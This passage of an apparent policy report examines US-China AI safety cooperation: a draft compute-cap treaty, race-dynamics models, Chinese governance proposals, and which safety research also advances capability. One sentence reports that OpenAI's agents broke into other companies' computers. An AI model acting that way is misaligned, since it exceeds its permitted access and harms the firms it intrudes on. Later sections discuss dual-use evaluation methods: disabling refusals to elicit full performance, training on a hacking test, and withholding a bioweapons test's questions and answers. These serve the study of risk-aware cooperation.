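| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The developer discloses its code and data, uses only listed methods, and needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
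| Further training of models that predate the treaty, above 10²³ | Banned |

These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek's R1, which unsettled American companies in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the cap. Companies could keep running their existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

Inspectors have to know where the chips are to enforce the cap. Within 120 days, every member would move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster would therefore be little use to a cheat. Checking a large cluster without learning its owner's secrets is a harder problem, which a later section discusses.

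A limit on operations loses its effect as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² operations would produce a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁴ today. Companies could then pass the intended limit without asking permission. So the draft would ban research that makes general AI more capable or more efficient to train. Members could not publish, teach or fund such research, or help another country with it.

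The council could order an inspection of a suspected secret site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. If a state broke the rules, members would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres, and other members would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

A weakness of these provisions is that the United States and China could each block a special inspection of itself, because both sit on the council, which can order one only by consensus. The other country would still have routine monitoring of declared sites, its own intelligence, and informants, whom the draft protects. If these pointed to a hidden project, that country would have to choose between sanctions, force and doing nothing, without the inspection that might have shown whether the project existed.

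Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready to sign such a treaty, and they suggest reaching it in stages that begin with transparency and confidence-building. The first stages would look much like Sheehan's talks, but their purpose would be to lead to a treaty. Sheehan thinks an agreement "with real teeth" is probably impossible at present, and concedes that his own approach may prove insufficient. Scher and colleagues argue that delay makes a treaty harder, because chips spread and methods improve.

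Support for preparing such limits grew among AI companies' own staff in 2026. On 28 July, 1,224 employees of leading laboratories published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research and that competition kept every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that they wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary; they did not ask for an immediate one.

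OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Nearly 10 percent of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with about 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind, according to a rough count based on LinkedIn profiles. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, said that the United States and China would be enough to start with. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the wording far too gentle, given how many experts see a serious chance of disaster. He wrote that a bridge would close at once if engineers disagreed about it in the same way. The letter shows that many people who build frontier AI want a way to slow it, but not that they would accept a cap below the models of 2025.

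### Whether a cap would freeze the American lead

A Chinese official could reasonably see the treaty as a way to contain China. According to a United Nations scientific panel cited by Tanner and colleagues, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. Under the draft treaty, American companies could keep running their best models on that hardware, while Chinese companies could not train models to match them.

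Rivals have agreed to unequal limits before, though those agreements have not always lasted. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for caps that force countries to give up what they already have. The treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each. In 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave.

Yet Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan, and several of its terms favour China. China would have the same veto as the United States. The gap between the two countries' models would remain, but it would no longer bring the United States closer to superintelligence, which was Aschenbrenner's main reason for wanting a lead. The draft also contains a presumption that members may sell AI chips to one another as long as inspectors can track them, so joining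 would open to China much of the market that American export controls now restrict. Washington could still refuse to sell chipmaking machines, because those sales need the council's consensus.

The draft would keep a gap of some months in models but let the much larger gap in hardware shrink. For the United States, this would be a far larger technology transfer than any safety dialogue involves. Monitoring would limit how China could use the chips while the treaty held, but China would keep them if the treaty collapsed. Scher and colleagues think this risk is smaller for chips, which last only a few years, than for the machines that make them.

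The treaty may also need stricter terms than it did in 2025. Scher and colleagues meant to stop AI development before AI could do much of the work of AI research. They warn that after that point governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. The signers say companies were close to that point in July 2026. Controls on running models would most restrict the country with the most chips, which would make the treaty fairer to China but harder to win support for in Washington.

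### Beijing's case

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping urged countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control" and to set up early warning and emergency response systems. China's government pairs this aim with a complaint about who benefits from AI. The conference's closing text, Beijing Review's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting* (2026), calls for "urgent actions" on the uneven distribution of resources and power, so that developing countries benefit equally. It also endorses open-source development and the sharing of research results and technical experience, while protecting intellectual property.

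The World AI Cooperation Organization is the new institution for this programme. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, after a Chinese initiative on AI governance in 2023 and an action plan on helping other countries build AI capacity in 2024 (Shanghai Municipal Government's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025)). Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). Its headquarters will be in Shanghai. RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists the new organization's main functions as aligning technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software.

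Many governments have good reason to find this attractive. Before a UN meeting on AI in July 2026, the organisers asked participants what mattered most. Tanner and colleagues report that governments chose help with building their own capacity, while most other groups put safety first. Relying on American models also carries a risk. MacCarthy argues that when US officials held back some of them in 2026, other countries saw that they could lose access overnight. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that a government has already downloaded.

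Beijing also accuses the United States of talking about shared dangers while trying to hold China back. Xiao (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that American export controls, investment limits and technology alliances make safety work politically difficult just when both countries need it. She asks Washington to stop viewing every part of AI governance through "technological containment". *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026) attacks Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that coordinates supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths.

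In her September article, Xiao turns the complaint into practical requests. She writes that Chinese and American researchers now have few chances to meet, and that some fear technical discussions will cause them trouble when they travel later. She suggests meeting online or in other countries. She also wants a regular technical working group, shared evaluation methods, notice of software vulnerabilities, and lists of infrastructure that is off limits to AI-run cyberattacks. None of this requires the United States to sell China chips or reveal how its companies train frontier models.

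Some of the shared vocabulary hides a disagreement. Sheehan notes that China's early AI regulations were meant to keep AI from disrupting the government's existing controls on information. Xiao's proposals include joint responses to AI-generated disinformation, which could draw American officials into decisions about what people in China may read. "Under human control" can likewise mean that a system obeys its operators or that it obeys the state. The two governments can work together on keeping systems under their operators' control without agreeing on obedience to the state, provided they write down which systems and failures they mean.

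### Whether the call for sharing is a way to catch up

China would gain more than the United States from fewer barriers to technology, because American export controls are aimed mainly at China. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* reports that China's plans for the organisation include removing barriers to the flow of "talent, data, and technologies". An American official could fairly read this as a request to lift export controls.

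The charge is incomplete, because Chinese companies also give away the weights of capable models, which American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use. Participants in the Brookings discussion said that these releases had helped other countries more than Chinese diplomacy had. Publishing weights also benefits companies that are behind, because it wins users who would otherwise pay the leader.

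How Beijing acts as Chinese models become more powerful is a better test of its commitment to openness. MacCarthy says that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed, and Tanner and colleagues' participants saw a shift to staged releases under commercial pressure. China has also proposed its own export controls on some AI technologies. Its government seems to favour openness where this helps its own companies or poses little danger, much as the American government does. There is also a sound safety reason for the change. Once a developer publishes the weights of a model that can run serious cyberattacks, nobody can recall them, so sharing such models widely conflicts with Beijing's own demand for human control.

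The new organisation is unlikely to resolve such conflicts between rivals, because the United States has not joined it. Participants in the Brookings discussion called it more "optics" than a source of clear commitments, and said it had no Western members and few African ones. They were wrong about Africa, because MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten African countries among the 29 founders. But the organisation's work of setting standards and supporting open-source software for its members does not give American and Chinese specialists a way to discuss a dangerous test result.

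A Chinese proposal for safety work can have value even if China wants to catch up. American officials can judge each item by what it would transfer, and an emergency contact would transfer very little whatever Beijing's motives. Sheehan's condition is that Washington should refuse to loosen chip controls in exchange for promises on safety, because a government that works on safety only as a concession will do it badly. He would walk away if looser controls were all Chinese officials wanted. Xiao asks only for no new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, which is less than Sheehan fears. Washington could agree to that and keep its existing controls. Beijing would then need to explain what it wants from the talks themselves, and Xiao admitted in September that it had not yet published an agenda.

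## Whether a shrinking lead makes a race more dangerous

If safety talks pass some technology to China, the American lead shrinks. People who want to keep that lead expect a leader to take fewer precautions when a rival is close behind. Economists and political scientists have examined this idea with mathematical models of a race. It holds in the simplest model, but in others a follower becomes more careful as it catches up, or both sides use a shared safety method to go faster.

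### How much safety a lead can buy

The simplest model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works without a disaster, so a level of 0.6 means a 40% chance of disaster.

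A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how much the team dislikes a rival winning. The team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The follower's options determine how careful the leader can be:

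1. The leader chooses a safety level s. To overtake, the follower has to make up the distance D, so it must choose a safety level below s − D.
2. If it does, it wins, and its expected payoff is just under s − D.
3. If it stays behind, the leader wins and avoids disaster with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the follower.
4. Overtaking pays when s − D is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

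The leader can therefore set its safety level no higher than D/e, or 1 if D/e is larger than 1. Above D/e, the follower prefers to cut corners and win. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6. If a leak halves the lead to 0.15, safety falls to 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 70 percent. If enmity also halves, to 0.25, safety returns to 0.6. In this model, cooperation that lowers enmity can therefore fully offset a leak if enmity falls by at least the same proportion as the lead. Armstrong and colleagues list "sharing technologies or discoveries" among the ways to lower enmity, so a single exchange could reduce both enmity and the lead. Nobody has measured enmity between the United States and China on this scale, and the model does not predict whether enmity or the lead would fall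 by a larger proportion.

The leak also hurts the follower, whose expected payoff drops from 0.3 to 0.15 because it still finishes second and the winner is now more reckless.

The value of the lead depends on how much time precautions take. One unit of capability in the model equals the speed a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If that would save a developer 20 months, a six-month lead is a D of 0.3. If it would save only three months, the same lead is a D of 2, and the leader could lose half of it and still take full precautions. The leak also does little harm if precautions take many years, as Lifland expects, because a lead of some months would add hardly any safety even without a leak.

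### What each side learns about the other

Safety talks also reveal how advanced each side is. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take the fewest risks when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model and got a more mixed result. In their version, a higher score improves a team's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee a win, and a number called decisiveness sets how much the score matters. A team whose score is 0.3 higher wins 57 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 86 percent of the time when it is 6.

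Learning a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. A state that finds itself far behind has little reason to take risks, but states that find themselves nearly level cut corners to get ahead. The second effect is larger in a highly decisive race between bitter rivals, so secrecy is safer there, while openness is safer in a less decisive race. With one set of values, which included enmity of 0.9, secrecy became safer than openness above a decisiveness of about 6.

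Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, shows that information can speed up a race too. The Americans saw that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in satellites and sped up their own delayed programme.

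If a few months' lead in AI could decide the outcome, as Aschenbrenner argues, the United States and China are in a close race with decisive stakes. Exchanging test results that showed Chinese models had almost caught up could then do harm even if Chinese engineers learned nothing from them. Reporting incidents without sharing scores or model details would carry less of this risk.

### When both sides spend added safety on speed

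If researchers found a cheap way to make many AI systems safer and told every company and government about it, the systems in use several years later might be just as dangerous as before. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* uses this scenario to introduce a model by Robert Trager and four co-authors of the trade-off between safety and performance. Their explanation is risk compensation, which means that people take more risks with an activity when it becomes safer. Competition strengthens the effect, because a company that uses the whole gain for safety may lose to one that uses it to improve performance.

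Armstrong and colleagues did not consider such a case, but their rules can be applied to it. If the lead is again 0.3 and the enmity 0.5, and both sides have a monitoring tool that catches a fifth of the accidents their own precautions miss, the follower still has to give up 0.3 of its precautions to overtake. The tool makes up for a fifth of that, so the follower's chance of success falls by only 0.24. The most safety the leader can now have without giving the follower a reason to overtake is 0.24/0.5, or 0.48, which is less than it had without the tool.

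| Share of missed accidents the tool catches | Chance of disaster if only the leader has it | Chance of disaster if both sides have it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| 20% | 27% | 52% |
| 50% | 13% | 35% |
| 80% | 4% | 14% |

A weak safety tool that both sides have is worse than no tool. A strong shared tool helps, because the follower soon has no precautions left to drop and cannot turn the rest of the gain into speed. In every row with a tool, the leader does better not to share it, because a safety method that only the leader has works like a longer lead.

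The kind of method matters too. A method that reduces how much precautions slow a team down helps the careful side more than the reckless one. If precautions slowed both teams by a quarter less, the leader could raise its safety level from 0.6 to 0.8 without losing its lead, because the follower would have to drop more precautions to make up the same distance. Here too, the leader would be safer still if it kept the method to itself.

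Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reach a similar result for states that learn about a technology over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy a weaker version it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. In one of their examples, with enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster from each attempt is below about 17 percent. If the risk is slightly higher, the trailing state prefers to wait. A safety method that cut the risk from just over 17 percent to just under it would therefore make a disaster more likely over the whole race.

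On this account, sharing a safety method raises the total risk when states are holding back their most powerful systems because of the danger, and the method makes those systems safe enough that states are tempted to deploy them, but still far from safe. If states already deploy the most powerful systems they have, they cannot trade the added safety for more power, so the method reduces the risk. Bitter rivals are more likely to be deploying their most powerful systems already, so a modest safety method is less likely to backfire between them than between states on better terms.

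American officials held back some models in 2026, so the condition for harm could realistically be met. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share a method until it reduces the danger substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead.

A net rise in risk is probably rare, though. Modeling Cooperation calls it "highly unlikely to apply in practice", because it requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for who wins. The table above assumes both, since the tool works however reckless its user is and the higher score always wins, however small the lead. Where luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting corners and would keep more of the added safety. Sharing will probably improve safety in most cases, but by less than engineers expect.

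### When catching up makes the follower safer

Stafford and colleagues also found cases in which a leak would reduce the danger by helping the state that is behind catch up. If that state still has a real chance of winning, it may deploy a system it barely understands. In one of their examples, each such deployment carries an 11 percent risk of disaster. Once the state has caught up, it can deploy an equally powerful system with a 1 percent risk, because it then knows more than that system requires.

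A leak to the follower makes the race safer only if enmity is high and the follower's less advanced technology is good enough to win with. A follower that is hopelessly behind, or does not much mind losing, holds back until it catches up, so a leak to it increases the danger. Armstrong and colleagues' model could not have produced the safer case, because in it a follower who stays behind never wins and extra knowledge does not make the follower's own work safer.

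*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence on how people behave when they fall behind. Several hundred participants played a game in pairs. A safe move advanced a player by one step and an unsafe move by one and a half, but unsafe moves also raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The two preregistered predictions failed, because raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no difference, and neither did participants' general attitude to risk.

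Players in the experiment took more risks when behind than when ahead, and more after an opponent's unsafe move. The link with the opponent's last move was strong, but the link with being ahead was weaker and statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The experiment gives some support to the idea that the side that is behind acts recklessly, but the danger fell on the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would harm both sides.

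*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model in which a shrinking lead can be a step toward safety. Two firms choose how fast to advance, and the danger grows as the more advanced firm moves further ahead of what safety research can handle. If the danger is great enough, the leader may slow down, let the follower catch up, and then keep pace with safety research alongside it. At a middling level of danger, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example, a leader whose rival never slows down chooses to race because slowing down would leave it worse off, though only by about 1.5 percent. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

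*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower, in return, stops pursuing the most dangerous ones. Offering cash instead would not work, because the leader could stop paying once it was far enough ahead. Shared knowledge leaves the follower able to resume the race if the leader cheats, and the bargain can hold even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly. When a great deal depends on winning, the bargain works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small.

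Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, argues that if every laboratory published its capability findings as soon as it had them, none could get ahead by rushing, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In an example with illustrative numbers, three laboratories pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months when racing and in 69 months at the jointly chosen pace. Gan adds that in practice laboratories publish late and leave things out, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals.

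This is consistent with the D/e result, where two equal teams take no precautions at all, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model either team can still win by cutting corners. With permanent and complete sharing, neither can, because each immediately gets whatever the other gains. A single leak narrows the gap, but the teams are still tempted to cut corners. Safety talks between the United States and China could produce such leaks, but nobody proposes that the two countries share everything they know about building AI.

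### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume one large prize. If AI instead brings many smaller advantages, a state loses less when its rival gets one first, so enmity is lower and the leader can take more safety precautions. China may not be competing for a single prize. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that, at least in public, China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. A follower that is not trying to overtake the leader does not pressure it to cut back on those precautions.

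Treating each country as a single actor is harder to defend. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which also models a two-player race, concedes that private companies and smaller states may be players too. A leading American laboratory's nearest rival is usually another American laboratory.

The formula can allow for several rivals. Each sets its own limit of D/e on the safety level, and the lowest limit applies. Suppose an American competitor is 0.1 behind with enmity of 0.2, which allows a safety level of 0.5. A Chinese competitor is 0.3 behind with enmity of 0.5, which allows 0.6. A small leak to China doesn't change the overall limit, because the American competitor's limit is still lower. A leak that halves the Chinese company's distance lowers the limit to 0.3. Whether a leak matters therefore depends on its size and on how intensely American companies are already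 competing with each other.

OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' computers long before anyone had won the race, which contradicts the assumption that only the winner can do harm. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions also affect the risk, they found that both sides take fewer precautions, because each bears the burden of its own but shares the benefit.

Counting the follower's accidents also changes the case for sharing a strong safety tool. Sharing the 80 percent tool from the table lowers the leader's safety from 0.96 to 0.86 but raises the follower's from 0.48 to 0.80. If accidents on either side were equally dangerous, the chance of disaster would fall from 28 to 17 percent. This estimate does not account for the two sides' weaker reasons to be careful. Sharing the 20 percent tool would still do harm.

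A narrower gap could also weaken agreements to slow down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that such an agreement lasts only while each country has time to respond to a secret advance by the other, and that this time runs out sooner when the two are more alike. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that restraint is harder to sustain the longer a firm can hide its progress. Contacts that narrow the lead but let each side notice cheating earlier would weaken an agreement in one way and strengthen it in another.

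### What would tell the models apart

Researchers could study events that suddenly narrowed the gap, such as DeepSeek's release in January 2025. If Armstrong and colleagues are right, the leading laboratories should have responded by spending less time on testing before release, or less of their compute on safety. If Stafford and colleagues' account of the reckless follower is right, the company that caught up should have become more careful with its most dangerous systems. Researchers would need to compare laboratories with and without close domestic rivals to separate the effect of Chinese competition from that of American competition.

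Developers may respond to a shared safety method by releasing systems they had been withholding. If they do this soon after the method becomes public, and serious incidents then become more frequent, they are using the added safety to move faster. They are not doing so if they keep withholding those systems and incidents fall.

Chinese companies have shifted towards staged releases and closed models. This is consistent with the idea that a follower grows more careful as it catches up, but the companies also have commercial reasons for the shift. It would be stronger evidence of caution if they also withheld dangerous abilities from paying customers.

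## Which safety knowledge also improves capability

Safety talks can shorten the American lead only if the knowledge shared also makes AI more capable. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research organisation RAND, describes several ways this can happen. Some safety methods improve capability directly, a developer could repurpose others, and discoveries from safety research may later inspire better designs. The evidence is much stronger for some methods than for others.

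### Training on human ratings

Training a model on human ratings makes it more obedient and more useful by teaching it to do whatever the raters want. RAND points out that this works for any values, so it can teach a model to respect freedom and equality or to follow Chinese Communist Party ideology. The gain in usefulness can be large. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model was better at following instructions, though it did not know more than the larger one.

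OpenAI also found that the training made models worse at some other tasks, and it limited the damage by mixing ordinary training text back in. Three years later the Chinese company Moonshot used a version of this remedy on a model described in *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Moonshot trained the model by trial and error on problems in mathematics, programming and science. Such training can erode a model's general ability, so Moonshot also trained it on a broad set of good examples at the same time. *Kimi Linear* cites OpenAI's 2022 paper for the technique.

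Moonshot needed only the published paper for this. Every leading developer now trains on human ratings, so talks about the basic method would transfer very little. Talks about how a company instructs its raters or catches models that flatter them could transfer more, because companies publish less about these practices.

### Reading a model's inner workings

Interpretability researchers try to find out which parts of a model do what. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described "induction heads". *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) explains these as pairs of components in different layers that together copy or complete a pattern. If a text has mentioned "Ms Okafor" and the word "Ms" comes up again, the pair detects what followed "Ms" last time and makes "Okafor" more likely to come next. When these pairs form during training, the model suddenly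 gets much better at learning from examples in its instructions.

The discovery explained part of a model's behaviour, which is useful for safety, but it also showed engineers what a more efficient design would have to be able to do. Standard models use a mechanism called attention, which compares every word in a text with every other, so doubling a text's length roughly quadruples the computation. More efficient mechanisms existed but produced worse models. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two simple memory tasks connected with Olsson's work to find out why. In one, a marker appears early in a string of letters and again at the end, and the model has to recall which letter followed it the first time. Attention got this right every time, while two of the more efficient designs scored 36 and 7 percent.

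Fu and colleagues then built a layer that needed little computation and could store and compare earlier words, and it also scored 100 percent. A small model that combined this layer with a little attention predicted ordinary web text better than a standard model of about the same size. Such hybrids also generated text 2.4 times as fast as standard models. *Zoology* (2023), which continued this research, acknowledges that it builds on interpretability.

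This is the clearest documented case of interpretability improving capability, but interpretability was only partly responsible. *Zoology* traces work on machines that recall associations back to 1969, long before anyone studied how language models work internally. It also found that computationally efficient designs of this type still lagged well behind attention, mostly because of poor recall. The layer from *Hungry Hungry Hippos* never replaced attention in the leading models.

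Mixing attention with layers that need less computation has lasted longer. Moonshot's Kimi Linear has three such layers for each layer of full attention. Zhang and colleagues report that it needs up to 75 percent less memory to keep track of a text, and writes up to six times as fast when the text is very long. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes Moonshot's much larger K3 model of 2026 as essentially a scaled-up version of the same design. RAND had warned that efficiency gains make AI no safer but help developers who are short of chips, such as Chinese companies under export controls. Moonshot is such a company, but Zhang and colleagues present their layer as an extension of an earlier efficient design, Gated DeltaNet, not as a product of interpretability. Their work shows how valuable efficient designs are to a Chinese laboratory, but it is much weaker evidence that safety research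 supplied one.

Sometimes engineers find an improvement before anyone explains it. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) studies how many models direct a large share of their attention to the first word of a text, whatever it means, a pattern researchers have linked to unstable training. A small addition to the model cuts that share from 46.7 to 4.8 percent and makes training much steadier, and the paper analyses why. Engineers already had this improvement, but an explanation like this could help them find others.

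### Tests for dangerous skills

The recall task, which helped researchers understand models, now also helps engineers build them. According to *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, it became popular as a way to judge with little compute whether a new design is promising. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) still uses a version of it, along with a test for induction heads, to compare a new efficient design with its competitors.

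A test for a dangerous skill could be useful in the same way. Suppose a government writes a hacking test in which a model has to break into a practice server and find a hidden password, and a program checks the answer. A developer who obtained the servers and the checking program could run a model through the test thousands of times and reinforce whatever it did on the successful attempts, which would make it better at hacking. RAND raises this as a possibility but cites no case of a developer doing it.

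A developer who could not train on a test might still use its scores to see which changes bring a model closer to a dangerous skill. Bucknall and colleagues also warn of "benchmark-chasing", in which developers work harder on an ability because a difficult test for it exists. They add that this could do good if the test measures safety. But *Safetywashing* (2024) reports that scores on some safety tests rise mainly with a model's general ability, so a developer who tries to do well on such a test may only build a more capable model.

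### Drawing out a model's best performance

To learn how dangerous a model could be, a tester has to get it to perform as well as it can. The techniques for this, known as elicitation, include better instructions, extra tools and many attempts. In 2022 researchers found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems raised an OpenAI model's accuracy from 17.7 to 78.7 percent. Bucknall and colleagues note that some reasoning models now have this instruction built in and that testers find it valuable too.

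The phrase came from research on improving models' reasoning, so it is not a leak from safety work, but it shows how much a good elicitation technique can improve a model's performance. A hacking test improves a model only after further training, while an elicitation technique works immediately on any model that responds to it, including one already in use. This makes elicitation techniques riskier to share than most other parts of a test.

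### The Bucknall framework

In April 2025 Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of possible cooperation against four risks. They asked whether work in each area would advance AI everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets unrelated to AI, or give a partner an opening for sabotage. The areas are verification research, writing protocols (agreed procedures and good practice), shared infrastructure such as software and computers, and evaluations, which test what models can do and how safe they are.

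| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | **Minimal.** It checks claims about a system without improving it, and partners can avoid the exceptions. | **Minimal.** Partners can limit checks to properties that both already know about. | **Minimal to moderate.** Work on checks built into chips may require details of the hardware, though some methods do not. | **Minimal to moderate.** A partner could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance, but open code and rewards for finding bugs reduce the risk. |
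| Protocols | **Minimal.** They record existing knowledge. | **Minimal.** Partners can keep to what both sides know. | **Minimal.** Broadly known facts are usually enough, and partners can leave out sensitive subjects. | **Minimal.** Nobody handles the AI systems themselves, though states sometimes bend standards to their own advantage. |
| Infrastructure | **Minimal to moderate.** General tools can help capability research but are not critical to it. | **Minimal to moderate.** A rival could use the tools for its own projects, but partners might notice. | **Moderate.** Building on national systems may reveal how they work. | **Moderate.** A partner could misuse shared computers or plant a backdoor. |
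| Evaluations | **Minimal to moderate.** Elicitation techniques may help, but much less than work aimed at capability. | **Minimal to moderate.** A rival could learn better elicitation techniques. | **Moderate.** Tests on weapons or cyberattacks need specialist knowledge. | **Minimal to moderate.** Access to a partner's model creates an opening, though the partner would probably notice misuse. |

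No rating is higher than moderate. But the ratings rest on expert reasoning, and nobody has measured how much knowledge leaks from work in each area. Bucknall and colleagues did not try to weigh the benefits, and they say their list of risks may be incomplete. All 22 authors work at institutions in Europe or North America, and Chinese experts might judge some of the risks differently, especially the risks of exposing their own hardware or networks.

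The table has no row for interpretability or for training on human ratings, two of RAND's three examples of dual-use safety work. By the same reasoning, joint interpretability research would deserve a rating of at least "minimal to moderate" for advancing AI everywhere, because interpretability work has already inspired new designs.

The specific topic can also matter more than the area it belongs to. Verification is one of the safer areas, but mathematical proofs about how a system behaves could reveal properties that its developers had not noticed. Joint standards for protecting model weights count as protocols, but careless work on them could expose weaknesses in a company's security. Conversely, Bucknall and colleagues think partners could compare how well different monitoring systems catch a misbehaving model without the risks of testing the models themselves.

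### Dividing up a test for biological weapons

Preventing terrorists from making biological weapons is an obvious shared interest. Brookings and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and its American and Chinese members have written about whether their governments could coordinate against misuse by such groups. Suppose the two governments wanted to test whether their companies' models would help someone make such a weapon. The work would have four steps:

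1. Biologists write questions about the stages of making a weapon, with an answer key.
2. Engineers switch off the model's refusals and try different instructions and tools until it performs as well as it can.
3. Graders mark the answers, or compare how well volunteers do with and without the model.
4. Officials compare the result with a threshold and decide what the company has to do.

The two sides could share some parts of this work without sharing the rest.

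| Part of the test | Share it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure: when to test, how many attempts to allow, who reviews the result | Yes | It describes good practice and contains no biology. |
| Threshold for action | Yes, in general terms | Both sides need to know what result would cause alarm. |
| Format for reporting incidents | Yes | It sets out what to report, such as the date, the type of harm and the response. |
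| Questions | No | They show which steps specialists consider difficult. |
| Answers | No | They could serve as instructions. |
| Elicitation methods | No | They could make other models more capable. |

The threshold needs careful wording. A weapon-maker would learn nothing useful from "The model gives a biology graduate substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen", but would learn where to concentrate from a threshold that named the laboratory step on which most amateurs fail. Sharing detailed scores would also show each side how advanced the other's models are, which can make a close race more dangerous. Reporting only whether a model is above or below the threshold would reveal much less.

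If each government keeps its questions secret, neither can be sure that the other's test is any good. To check, both could privately test the same five open-weight models and compare only the rankings. Two unrelated tests would produce the same ranking about once in 120 tries. Matching rankings would still be weak evidence, because more capable models tend to do better on difficult tests in any subject. The comparison would be more informative if the models had similar general capabilities and some of their developers had removed the relevant biology from the training data.

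Evaluators can also run a test without revealing its questions to the model's owner. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of secure computing environments for this purpose. Until such methods are reliable, the division in the table would let the two governments agree on what to look for and how to respond without sharing the dangerous knowledge.

### Whether to avoid technical subjects altogether

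RAND's commentary concludes that it may be safer for the United States to avoid technical cooperation with China. It suggests that the two countries instead discuss how each manages risk, where to draw red lines, how to report incidents and how to run an AI safety institute. The United States could learn from some of these talks. By January 2025, all three of China's sets of AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still considering how such a system should work. RAND also argues that specialists who get to know each other now will find it easier to cooperate later. It cites the American sharing of nuclear locks with the Soviet Union, which earlier contacts between experts had made easier.

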